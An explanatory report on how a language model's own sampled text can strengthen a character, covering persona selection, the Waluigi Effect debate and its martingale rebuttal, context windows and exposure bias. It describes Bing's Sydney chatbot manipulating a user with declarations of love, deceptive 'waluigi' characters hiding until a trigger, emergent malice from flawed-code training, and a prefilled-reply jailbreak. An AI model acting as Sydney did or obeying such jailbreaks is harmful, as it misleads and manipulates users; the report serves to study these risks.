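# How a language model's own output can strengthen a character, and whether one-shot probabilistic answering avoids it

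## How a language model writes text and what it means for a character to take over

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating that prediction. The program predicts which words or fragments of words might come next, ordinary code picks one and adds it to the text, and the program predicts again from the longer text. What a chatbot has already written therefore affects what it writes next. One worry is that a character, meaning a pattern of speech and conduct such as that of a helpful assistant or a villain, can be strengthened by its own lines until the text expresses nothing else. One proposed solution is a system that answers each question once, with a probability, and never takes its own answers as input. Judging either idea requires understanding this loop and distinguishing the several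 meanings of "take over".

### Predict, sample, append

The unit of text is the *token*, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or an emoji. The *context* is all the text available to the model when it makes a prediction. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The network outputs only these probabilities, so at this stage no token has been chosen.

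In this example, the numbers are invented and each word counts as one token. In a scene from a play, Anna asks Ben to help her carry a sofa upstairs, and the script has reached Ben's reply. The model gives "Sure" a probability of 60%, "I" 30% and "No" 10%. The code around the model draws one of these words at random in those proportions, which is called *sampling*. It draws "I", appends it to the script and runs the model again. The code then draws "suppose", which has a probability of 50% after "I", and "so", which has a probability of 80% after "I suppose". Ben's reply is "I suppose so". Before the first draw, the chance of exactly this reply was 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12%.

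This cycle is called *autoregressive generation*. "Sure" was twice as likely as "I" at the start, but once "I" is in the script, the model conditions every later prediction on it. A token that the code just drew enters the network the same way as one that a person typed.

A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how strongly the draw favours more likely tokens. The code raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model predicted them. At T = 0.5 Ben's 60, 30 and 10% become about 78, 20 and 2%, and at T = 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19%. As T approaches zero, the probability that Ben begins with "Sure", the most likely token, approaches 100%. Temperature changes the draw but not the network, so at any setting other than 1 the text comes from a different distribution than the one the model predicted.

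### Inferring who is speaking

Developers usually train a chatbot's model in two stages. In *pre-training*, they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of mostly human text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, they adjust it further towards the conduct they want, for example by rewarding helpful replies. The loop just described starts when someone uses the model to write. It doesn't occur during pre-training on human text, because each next token comes from the document rather than from the model's own draw.

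Pre-training can still produce something like a cast of characters, because knowing who is speaking helps a model predict what comes next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant. A model that infers the persona from the opening lines will predict the rest better.

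*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, turned this into a general view of language models. It compares a trained model to the laws of physics, because the model is a rule that turns the current state of a text into the next state. The model is the *simulator*, and the characters that appear in its text are *simulacra*. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge, not those laws. Similarly, a character in generated text may scheme or plead, but the rule that produces the text does not favor any outcome and would continue the lines of the character's enemy equally well.

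Bayesian inference makes "working out who is speaking" precise. Suppose Ben is either willing or grudging. The *prior* is the probability of each possibility before Ben replies. The *likelihood* is the probability that Ben would produce the words in his reply under each possibility. Multiplying the two for each possibility, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, gives the *posterior*, which is the probability of each possibility given those words.

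| | Prior | Likelihood of "I suppose so" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing Ben | 80% | 5% | 0.04 | 1/3 |
| Grudging Ben | 20% | 40% | 0.08 | 2/3 |

The products add up to 0.12, the same 12% that the token-by-token calculation gave, because an ideal predictor's forecast is an average of what the possible speakers would say, weighted by how probable each speaker is. The three words raise the probability that Ben is grudging from one in five to two in three. If a grudging Ben would next complain about his back 30% of the time and a willing Ben 3% of the time, the forecast for that complaint rises from 8.4% to 21%. Drawing "Sure" instead would have lowered both the probability that Ben is grudging and the forecast for the complaint.

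In the simulator view, as Cleo Nardo describes it in the 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a model begins with a prior over all the processes that could generate text, and the prompt updates that prior "in a roughly-bayesian way". The output then blends every process that the prompt has not ruled out. The update is only roughly Bayesian because a real network approximates the ideal calculation. The essay also conjectures that bad characters are attractors.

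Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the blend with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because no object was fixed at the start. A chatbot that first wrote the object down in a hidden note would behave differently, since the note would be part of the context. Shanahan and colleagues treat a chatbot's character the same way, as a distribution over possible characters that narrows as the dialogue goes on, though they take no position on whether the network represents those characters explicitly.

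### The persona selection model

The current statement of the view is *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The three researchers don't claim the view is original. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Users of a chatbot mostly meet this character, and its traits largely explain what the chatbot does. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on the same material, accordingly treats the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one passing role among many.

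Their best evidence comes from cases where training a model on one behavior unexpectedly changes others. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without being asked, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the models were learning what sort of character would write such code, since someone who quietly sabotages a program is more likely to be malicious in general. As this explanation predicts, when the training prompts openly request flawed code, the model learns to write the same code but the wider malice does not appear. Research on the internals of OpenAI's GPT-4o supports the explanation too. A feature that strongly controls this effect is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training documents.

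Later work looks for such traits in the base model itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) searched 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, for directions in the network's activity that steer its text towards a trait such as "evil". The researchers spaced the checkpoints most closely early in pre-training, when they thought personas were most likely to emerge, and repeated the work on a second open model, Apertus, to test whether the effect was specific to OLMo-3. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) draws another prediction from the theory, that if post-training selects a persona that already exists, the base model should reveal a good deal about how the finished chatbot behaves.

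Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is a neutral engine and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism that switches between personas, so that the system as a whole pursues a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged.

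One of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the view of the model as a neutral engine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message, in the user's voice, about a coin flip. Heads meant that the model would get a harmless dice problem, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. The persona may be leaking into other voices, or the cause may lie outside any persona, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Marks and colleagues also expect that post-training on a much larger scale could leave more room for goals that belong to no persona, though they had not noticed their model's predictions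 getting worse during 2025.

They also raise the possibility that a model simulates a whole story as well as a character. Some stories begin with a helpful assistant and end with a corrupted one. In that case the corrupted character would take over because of the plot, and we could not have predicted it even from full knowledge of the Assistant's traits at the start.

### Sydney

Character takeover became a public topic in February 2023, when Microsoft opened a chat feature in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. The feature ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received the user's message, recent conversation history, search results and standing instructions from Microsoft for each reply, so its input included the chatbot's earlier replies.

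Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing's chatbot for two hours and described the conversation in a column, which The Irish Times reprinted as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). At first the chatbot introduced itself as Bing and politely declined to reveal its code name. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self" and pressed the chatbot to describe its own. It produced lines about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive. After about an hour it said that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. For much of the next hour it kept returning to this theme whenever Roose changed the subject, and it insisted that his marriage was unhappy. When Roose finally asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave sound advice, with links, and then went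 back to declaring its love.

Sydney had been the developers' code name for the project, Fortune (2023) reported that week, so the model did not invent the name during the exchange. The New York Times put the exchange on its front page, according to a later Fortune (2023) report.

After the first week of testing, Microsoft had already reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company had not designed. It suggested that this happens because a long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model tends to mirror the tone of the person asking. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, with the context wiped after each session. By April it was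 calling the problem "conversational drift".

### What "takeover" can mean

In this report, takeover means a lasting change after which the text expresses one character that wasn't requested in the prompt or by the developers. People also use the word more loosely, mixing up selection, strengthening and persistence.

*Selection* happens when something outside the model's output determines the character. A stage direction saying that Ben resents his sister makes the grudging Ben more likely from his first word. Jailbreak prompts and training on flawed code shift a chatbot's character in the same way. None of this needs a feedback loop, so the change would show up in a single prediction, before the model had written anything.

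*Strengthening* happens when the model gives a character more weight as the text grows, without further outside prompting. For example, Anna stops talking, Ben continues, and each of his sour remarks makes the next one more likely. This requires the model's output to be fed back into its context. If Anna keeps goading him, the transcript may look much the same, but her lines could be causing the entire effect.

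*Persistence* means that the character remains after its cause is gone. For example, someone deletes the stage direction, and Ben stays grudging because his earlier lines are still on the page. Here too, the model's output has to sustain the character, so it isn't persistence if Ben stays grudging while the stage direction is still in the script.

There is good reason to think that a character's own lines can strengthen that character. Marks and colleagues describe a common way to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request. An attacker writes the first words of the chatbot's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", and the model continues in the same spirit. This is selection, because the attacker supplies the words. But it shows that a few words in the Assistant's voice can determine how the Assistant continues, and in ordinary generation the model writes such words itself.

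The Sydney episode seems to involve both selection and persistence, and the transcript can't separate them. Roose's questions about a shadow self look like selection, and he conceded that they may have made unhinged replies more likely. The declarations of love grew over the second hour, but Roose was talking throughout. The best evidence for persistence is that the chatbot returned to romance after Roose's request about a rake, which gave it no reason to do so. Even then, his earlier questions may well have remained in the context beside the chatbot's earlier answers. Microsoft's fix doesn't separate the two explanations either, because wiping the context removes both the questions and the answers. A cleaner test would delete the user's provocations, keep the model's replies and see whether the character persisted.

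The distinction also matters for AI designs that are meant to answer without acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed one such design, the Scientist AI, which combines a model of the world with a component that uses it to answer questions. Any model that explains human data well must contain hypotheses about agents, because the data record people planning, bargaining and lying. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, accept this and argue that a system can predict agents without being one. They consider a posterior that explains its data "through a hidden strategic actor", and reply that serious harm would still require a rare, coordinated pattern of errors. When a language model generates text, a hypothesis about the speaker can gain weight because the sampled words become evidence. A further question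 is whether a hypothesis about an agent inside a world model could gain weight in a similar way if the system's answers are never added to its evidence.

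## What sampled text does to the model's uncertainty about who is speaking

The reply "I suppose so" raised the probability of a grudging Ben from one in five to two in three. Each sour reply makes another more likely, and an ideal predictor that conditions on its own samples usually ends up nearly certain of one speaker. But sampling doesn't favor any speaker beyond his initial probability, so the predictor settles on the grudging Ben in about one run in five, which was his probability before the first reply.

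### The forecast as a weighted mixture

Call the text so far x, a possible next token t, and a character s. The weight w(s | x) is the posterior probability that s is the one speaking, given the text so far. If s is speaking, the next token is t with probability p(t | x, s). The model's forecast averages over the characters:

p(t | x) = Σₛ w(s | x) · p(t | x, s)

The symbol Σₛ means "add up over all the characters". Once the code has drawn t and appended it, Bayes' rule gives each character a new weight:

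w(s | x, t) = w(s | x) · p(t | x, s) / p(t | x)

So a character gains weight when the sampled token was more likely to come from that character than from the mixture. If Ben's whole reply counts as one draw, "I suppose so" was 40/12 times as likely to come from a grudging Ben as from the mixture, so the grudging Ben's weight grew by that factor.

Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, states the simulator view in essentially this form and calls the weights "amplitudes". Recent experiments have found something that behaves like such a table of weights in real networks, though nobody wrote one into them. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compares a model's surprise at text written in character under two prompts. When the prompt names the character, surprise is low from the first token. Under the model's ordinary prompt, it starts much higher and falls towards the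 same level over several dozen tokens, as one would expect if weight were moving from the Assistant to the role. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) puts a growing list of first-person statements from one persona into the context and expresses the network's internal state as a blend of persona directions, with shares that add up to one. The matching persona's share rose as the list grew and ended at 0.96, averaged over three personas.

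Nobody knows a pre-trained model's true prior over personas, so neither result can show that the updating is exact. In both cases, the model was also reading text it had been given. The results are therefore evidence about the update rule, but they don't show what happens when the model generates the text itself.

### Why the weights have no average direction

Suppose that the code draws each token from exactly the forecast p(t | x). To find the expected weight of a character after the next draw, multiply each possible new weight by the probability of the token that leads to it, and add up over the tokens:

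Σₜ p(t | x) · [w(s | x) · p(t | x, s) / p(t | x)] = w(s | x) · Σₜ p(t | x, s) = w(s | x)

Because the forecast cancels and the character's probabilities add up to one, the expected new weight equals the old weight. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

Ben has a 12% chance of saying "I suppose so", which raises the weight of the grudging Ben from 20% to 67%. He has an 88% chance of saying something else, which lowers the weight to about 13.6% on average. The two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, since 0.12 × 0.667 + 0.88 × 0.136 is 20%, the starting weight. Likewise, after he says "I suppose so", the expected weight following his next reply is still 67%. One sour line therefore makes further sour lines likelier than they were at the start, but the weight isn't expected to keep rising.

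The weights still move, but a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges to a limit. If the characters keep writing differently enough to be distinguishable from the text, each weight can only converge to 0 or 1. The model therefore ends up committed to one character. Since the average weight never changes, the probability that it commits to a given character equals that character's starting weight. A character that starts at 0.2 ends at 1 in 20% of runs and at 0 in the other 80%.

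Multiplying the forecasts for successive tokens gives the probability of a complete text, Σₛ w(s) · p(text | s), where w(s) is the starting weight of character s. The text would have the same probability if one character were picked at random according to these weights before the first word and then wrote everything. So the model in the game of twenty questions, which fixed no object in advance, produces the same distribution of finished games as a model that secretly chose one at the start, provided its updating is exact.

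The martingale property also limits the chance that a character takes over temporarily. If a villain starts with a weight of 1%, the chance that its weight *ever* reaches 50% is at most 2%. If the chance were higher, we could stop each run when the weight reached 50%, and the average weight over all runs would exceed 1%, which the martingale property rules out.

The proof covers only tokens that the model samples. Anna's lines come from outside the model, so the weight of the grudging character can keep rising on average as long as she goads Ben. The proof also fails if the temperature isn't 1 or the network updates imperfectly.

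Researchers have tested a closely related property on real models. When the order of the data doesn't matter, an ideal predictor's forecast for the next item should also be a martingale, meaning that letting the model generate some items and read them back shouldn't change the forecast on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on simple synthetic data with models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts could pass the test over short self-generated continuations, but they drifted over longer ones. The paper calls this drift "introspective hallucination" because the model's forecasts changed in response to nothing but its own output.

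Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same commonsense question repeatedly, one letter per line, and recorded the exact probability of each option as the list grew. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When they put five independently drawn answers into the prompt first, most of the early shift disappeared. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove there is one.

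These tests concern answers and data points, so their results don't automatically apply to characters. Order matters in a story. If a character plans to reveal a secret on page ten, the predicted probability of a confession rises as page ten approaches, even though the model's weight on each possible character hasn't changed.

### The argument that bad characters are attractors

In March 2023, weeks after the Sydney episode, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argued that the process does tend in a bad direction. In the essay, a "luigi" is the character the developers asked for, and a "waluigi" is its opposite, which may be posing as the luigi. The names come from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Waluigi is the scheming counterpart of the good-natured Luigi.

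The essay makes two easily confused claims, which a later post, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, names separately. The Waluigi *effect* is the claim that training a model towards a property makes it easier to bring out the opposite. The essay's reasons are that rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them, that describing a hero in detail almost describes the villain as well, and that stories with protagonists usually have antagonists. These reasons all concern the bad character's starting weight in the mixture. The "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture" is about what happens as the text grows.

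Nardo's example is a chatbot whose prompt shows it declaring that it hates croissants. The speaker may be sincere, or may secretly love croissants and be hiding it from the authorities. Some lines, such as a declaration of love for croissants, are quite likely from the pretender and very unlikely from the sincere character. As long as the model gives the pretender some probability, such a line has some chance of appearing at every step, and if it appears, it permanently rules out the sincere character. No line rules out the pretender in the same way, because the pretender is willing to write anything the sincere character would. Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation will leave only the pretender. The essay cites Bing's chatbot as evidence, because in a published list of its misbehaviour the chatbot turns rude and never becomes polite again.

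The Bing evidence is weak because people who collect examples of a chatbot behaving badly have little reason to include conversations that recovered. One commenter on the essay suspected that the quick collapses in circulation were cherry-picked. The theoretical argument is more interesting because each step sounds right, but the conclusion contradicts the martingale proof.

### Luigi writes A, Waluigi writes A or B

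The essay's reasoning is faulty, as leogao pointed out in the comments, because a chance of collapse at every token makes collapse certain only if that chance doesn't shrink too fast. It does shrink, because each token that doesn't reveal a bad character is some evidence that there isn't one. Unless the good character started with zero probability, there is some probability that the collapse never happens.

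In Vivek Hebbar's example, Luigi always writes A, while Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability. The two start with equal weight, so the first token is B with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. If it is B, Luigi is ruled out, and if it is A, the odds become two to one in Luigi's favour, because he was twice as likely to write it.

| As so far, with no B | Weight of Waluigi | Chance that the next token is B | Chance of getting this far without a B |
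|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 9/16 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 1025/2048 |
| n | 1/(2ⁿ + 1) | 1/(2(2ⁿ + 1)) | 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ |

The right-hand column approaches one half and never falls below it. B therefore eventually appears in half of all runs, a fraction equal to Waluigi's starting weight. The first step also shows the martingale. Waluigi's weight drops to 1/3 with probability 3/4 and jumps to 1 with probability 1/4, so its average stays at 1/2.

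No single token rules Waluigi out, as Nardo's essay says, but a long run of As very nearly does. Luigi is certain to write ten As in a row, while Waluigi has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Evidence for Luigi therefore builds up gradually, whereas a single token other than A is enough to identify Waluigi. The essay connects its argument to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast evidence builds up on average when one character is really doing the writing. This asymmetry does affect how soon the model settles on each character, but not how often it settles on each.

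If the code instead samples every token using only the original prompt, Waluigi's weight stays at 1/2, and B keeps its 25% chance at every position. B then appears within the first ten tokens in 94% of runs, compared with just under 50% when the model reads its own output. Averaged over all runs, a quarter of the tokens are Bs either way. When the model reads its own output, the Bs are concentrated in half of the runs and the other half have none, whereas sampling from the prompt alone puts a few Bs in nearly every text and gives no text a consistent author. Which is worse depends on whether a single bad line or a sustained bad character is the greater concern.

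Nardo's answer to the example was that training would already have removed a Waluigi who gives himself away half the time, because he is so obvious. The ones that survive would deceive from the outset, each waiting for its own trigger phrase. Suppose Waluigi writes A for a hundred tokens and then only B. The hundred As are no evidence either way, so his weight stays at 1/2. The next token shows which character is writing, and it is B half the time. Concealing himself well delays that token but doesn't change the probability that it is B. If the user has to type the trigger, the probability can change, but then the user has selected the character and the model's own output hasn't strengthened it.

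### What limited memory adds

Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski defended the conjecture on different grounds. The martingale proof assumes that the model conditions on everything written so far, but a real model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens that it can read at once. If the text outgrows the window, the model can't condition on all of it, so evidence against Waluigi can't accumulate indefinitely.

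If the model in Hebbar's example has a window of ten tokens, it conditions on only the last ten As, however long the string. Waluigi's weight then never falls below 1/1025, and the chance of a B never falls below 1/2050 per token. Because this chance stops shrinking, a B is certain to appear eventually. On average, the first one arrives about 2,050 tokens after the window has filled with As. If Waluigi writes only Bs after that, the window soon fills with them and Luigi never returns.

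Nardo illustrates why forgetting breaks the martingale with a text that begins with a 3 and continues with only 0s and 1s. The 3 counts heavily against the hypothesis that the author is writing only 0s and 1s. But the 3 will eventually drop out of the context window, and the hypothesis will then gain weight. This gain is predictable in advance, and changes in a martingale are not.

The assumption that Waluigi never goes back to writing A matters a great deal. Hebbar's original Waluigi keeps tossing a coin after his first B. Eventually he writes ten As in a row, which takes 2,046 tokens on average. By then the last B has left the window, and Luigi's weight returns to 1024/1025. Over a very long text the model goes back and forth, and the window contains only As just over half the time. Forgetting alone therefore makes the model's confidence in either character temporary. It favours Waluigi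 only if he stops pretending permanently. Nardo's toy model has this feature, because its bad character prints an unfriendly token with probability 10% while disguised, and then prints only unfriendly tokens for as long as one is visible.

The figure of 1/1025 also assumes that the model treats the ten As in a full window as the first ten tokens of a text. Suppose instead that the model had learned from documents a thousand tokens long, with its window falling anywhere in them. A Waluigi who never goes back would have turned within the first few tokens of nearly every document, so ten As from a random position would be much stronger evidence for Luigi, and Waluigi's weight would be about 1 in 512,000. B would still come eventually if the code kept generating forever, but only after a text vastly longer than anything in the training data.

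Nardo conceded in this exchange that transitions to waluigis "aren't inevitable". The finite window, Nardo said, biases the process towards characters that a short text can establish, which favours waluigis, but a good character can instead fall into other states that a model seldom leaves. One is endless repetition. If the window contains only "the dog and the dog and", the most likely continuation is more of the same, and since the oldest words drop off as new ones arrive, the text in the window barely changes. Nardo added in a follow-up that waluigis aren't even the most likely states of this kind.

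### Long context windows

The debate took place when context windows of a few thousand tokens were normal. GPT-4, released that same month, came in versions with 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. Even then, Neel Nanda doubted in a comment on Nardo's follow-up that deletion mattered, because users rarely filled the larger window. Developers now offer windows of a million tokens. As long as a conversation fits inside its window, no text is deleted, so limited memory doesn't contribute to a takeover and the odds of one are those given by the martingale.

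Once the text overflows the window, the waiting times grow with the window's size. In Hebbar's example, the average wait for a B is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ tokens with a window of only 100 tokens. A subtler Waluigi, who reveals himself less often, can take over sooner because his good behaviour is then weaker evidence against him, but if he reveals himself too rarely, he will seldom take over. With even starting weights, his best rate is a little more than one revelation per window, and the average wait is still about 3.6 windows, or 3.6 million tokens for a window of a million. An ordinary chat never gets that far. An agent that works for days might, although the code around it will probably have summarised its history by then. What happens after that depends on what the summary keeps.

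Which text the code deletes also matters. Another commenter, Robert_AIZI, pointed out that the code can keep the opening of the text and delete from the middle. His version of the toy model adds a special token that the model never writes itself, but that makes it behave as the good character whenever the token is in the window. If the code keeps that token at the top, an endless run of friendly tokens is stable. Chatbots commonly work like this, with the developer's standing instructions accompanying every reply, as Microsoft described for Bing. Instructions don't guarantee the good character, since a waluigi can also appear under a prompt that describes a luigi, but they are evidence for it that is never deleted from the window.

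Nardo argued that long windows make absorbing states harder to leave, because more evidence makes the model more certain about who is speaking. Once a B enters a million-token window, it stays visible for the next million tokens. A longer window therefore makes a collapse less likely, but also makes it harder to recover from one by waiting for the model to forget. However, models recall some parts of a very long context poorly, so old evidence can lose influence before the code deletes it.

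### Good characters who pose as bad ones

The attractor argument relies on there being lines that reveal a bad character because a good one would never write them. A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* pointed out that fiction is full of exceptions, such as the gruff man with a heart of gold, the double agent, and the hero who has to convince the villains that he is one of them. Tomek Korbak made the related point that the network's final step, which turns its scores into probabilities, never produces an exact zero, so Luigi, the good character, can always return.

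A small change to Hebbar's example shows how much this matters. Suppose Luigi writes B once in a hundred tokens, as a bluff or a slip. Starting from equal weights, one B cuts Luigi's weight to about 2%. Each A after that nearly doubles his odds, and after six As in a row his weight is back above one half. A single B no longer rules him out permanently, and when Luigi really is the author, his weight still goes to 1 in the long run.

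Nardo thought such double agents had very little weight and would be little comfort anyway. A hero convincingly disguised as a villain still writes a villain's lines, and may well hand over the same dangerous information. Another commenter suggested that stories in which a good character turns bad are more common than stories that then bring the character back, so after a revealing line, a model might become 95% confident that the villain is speaking and stay near that level. Someone could check which kind of story is more common by counting both in the books and forums in the training data.

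### More than one way to split the mixture

Nardo points out that the same model can be described with different lists of characters, though the discussion so far has treated the list as given. Suppose a model continues the sentence "Alice tosses a coin 100 times and the results were". Its forecast might be a mixture of a fair coin with a weight of 90%, a coin that always lands heads with 5%, and a coin that always lands tails with 5%. The same forecast also fits a single strange coin with a weight of 100%, which behaves fairly most of the time, or 2¹⁰⁰ separate coins that each produce one fixed sequence. All three descriptions are of the same model and give every sequence the same probability. But after twenty heads in a row, the heads-only coin has nearly all the weight in the first description, while the single coin's weight in the second hasn't changed.

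Nardo's follow-up also moves the weights to *premises*, which are complete rules for producing a text. A premise can contain several characters who change over time, so it can cover the possibility that Marks and colleagues raised, that the model simulates a story in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupted. For example, a model could have only one premise, in which an assistant starts out good and has a one in a thousand chance, at each token, of turning bad permanently. After a thousand tokens, the assistant would have turned bad in 63% of runs. The martingale property would hold throughout, because the premise's weight would stay at 1, but it would not prevent this change.

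One could instead split this model into many premises, one for each moment at which the assistant might turn. The weights then do move, but by the proof, the "turns within a thousand tokens" premises win as often as their combined starting weight, which was already 63%. One commenter on the original essay asked why the mixture should include a character who behaves like Luigi forever. If it doesn't, runs without a collapse had zero probability from the start, so leogao's objection no longer applies and collapse is certain even without limited memory.

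Before a model writes anything, it already implies a probability that a B, a threat, or a declaration of love will appear somewhere in the next thousand tokens. This probability doesn't depend on which list of characters we use to describe the model. As the model samples from its own forecasts with the whole text in view, the probability rises and falls, but its average change is zero. Reading its own output therefore can't make the event more common than the model implied at the start. That initial probability can be high, though, and was 63% in the example of the corruptible assistant.

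## Why the feedback can favour one character over another

Sampling is guaranteed to favour no character on average only if the code draws every token from exactly the model's forecast, and most deployed systems don't do this. Even in systems that do, the guarantee holds only relative to the model's own forecasts. The model may still write a hundred lines that human authors would not have written, or that nobody could have predicted from its forecast for the first line. So a character can gain from the feedback either because the code draws from something other than the forecast, or because the model's forecasts respond to its own text differently from an ideal predictor's.

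Small networks can come close to the ideal. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on sequences from a known mixture of sources. They had the networks write thousands of sequences from an empty context and used the token counts to work out which source each sequence resembled. The sources appeared in roughly their original proportions, so writing at length had not favoured any of them. A chatbot differs from these networks in its sampling method, its training data, how well it updates on the text so far, and what its developers did to it after that training. Each of these differences can make the feedback favour one character over another.

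### Sampling that favours likely tokens

The simplest departure is a temperature below 1. In the example of Luigi, who always writes A, and Waluigi, who writes A or B, the forecast for the first token is 75% A and 25% B. At a temperature of 0.5 the code squares these numbers, which gives 0.5625 and 0.0625, and rescales them to 90% and 10%. The network's update doesn't depend on the temperature, so an A still lowers Waluigi's weight to 1/3 and a B still raises it to 1. His expected weight after one token is therefore

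0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

and no longer 0.5. The same bias acts at every later token. B eventually appears in about 15% of runs, compared with 50% at a temperature of 1 and about 85% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, B never appears.

Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. If the code keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to reach 95% of the probability, B drops out after four As, when its chance falls to 1/34. From then on B can't be drawn, so Waluigi can't reveal himself.

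In this example, sharpening helps the well-behaved character only because his typical token is the more likely one. Sharpening acts on tokens, and the most likely token may not come from the most likely character. Suppose that a willing Ben has a weight of 60% and picks evenly among ten friendly replies, while a grudging Ben has a weight of 40% and always says "Fine". Each friendly reply then has a probability of 6%, and "Fine" has 40%. At a temperature of 1, the expected weight of the grudging Ben stays at 40%. At 0.5 it rises to 82%, and near zero it approaches 100%. Low temperatures therefore favour characters with stock phrases over characters who could say the same thing in many ways.

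An experimenter can easily detect this bias by generating texts from the same prompts at a temperature of 1, with no tokens discarded, and checking whether the favoured character loses its advantage.

### Text unlike anything in training

A network pre-trained on human text gets its own writing as input only when it is used, and that writing includes mistakes no human author would have made. This mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*.

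The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recordings. Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of how to get back from the verge, so a car trained on them may steer badly once it has drifted a little, and then drift further. Writing text is a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 10 of 100 then means 91 mistakes in total. Summing over all the steps where the first mistake could happen gives about εH²/2 expected mistakes in a text of H steps, as long as ε × H is small. With ε at 0.1%, the expected number is 4.9 in 100 steps and 18.8 in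 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected number of mistakes. If mistakes did not spread, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace this quadratic bound to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that mistakes do grow this quickly in some very simple problems with only three possible situations.

One remedy is to train the learner on situations it gets itself into. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts, and the expert marks the right action at every point the learner reached. The recordings then include recoveries. If a wrong action and the recovery from it never add more than a fixed amount μ to the total error, that error grows with μ × H rather than H². If mistakes are irreversible, μ can be as large as H, and the quadratic growth returns. Reinforcement learning in a chatbot's post-training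 has a partly similar effect, because it scores text the model wrote itself. But a single score for a whole reply carries less information than a correction at every step.

Foster and colleagues found that the quadratic growth also depends on how the learner is scored in training. The older analysis counts wrong actions. Language models instead train on the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the network more the less probability it gave to the token that came next. Summed over a document, this loss measures how well the network predicts the whole text. In the example above, a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps adds up to a 9.5% chance of making any mistake. Training on the logarithmic loss directly limits the chance of making any mistake in the whole text, and this limit needn't rise as the texts get longer. If it doesn't, the total error grows at most in proportion to length.

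The proof relies on the fact that the learner and the expert are equally likely to disagree somewhere in a text whichever of them writes it, because they write the same thing until they first disagree. A learner that performs well on the expert's texts therefore also performs well on its own. In small experiments with transformers that generate text, imitation quality was largely independent of text length, as the theory predicts, but the results were less clear than in the tests on simulated walking and an Atari game.

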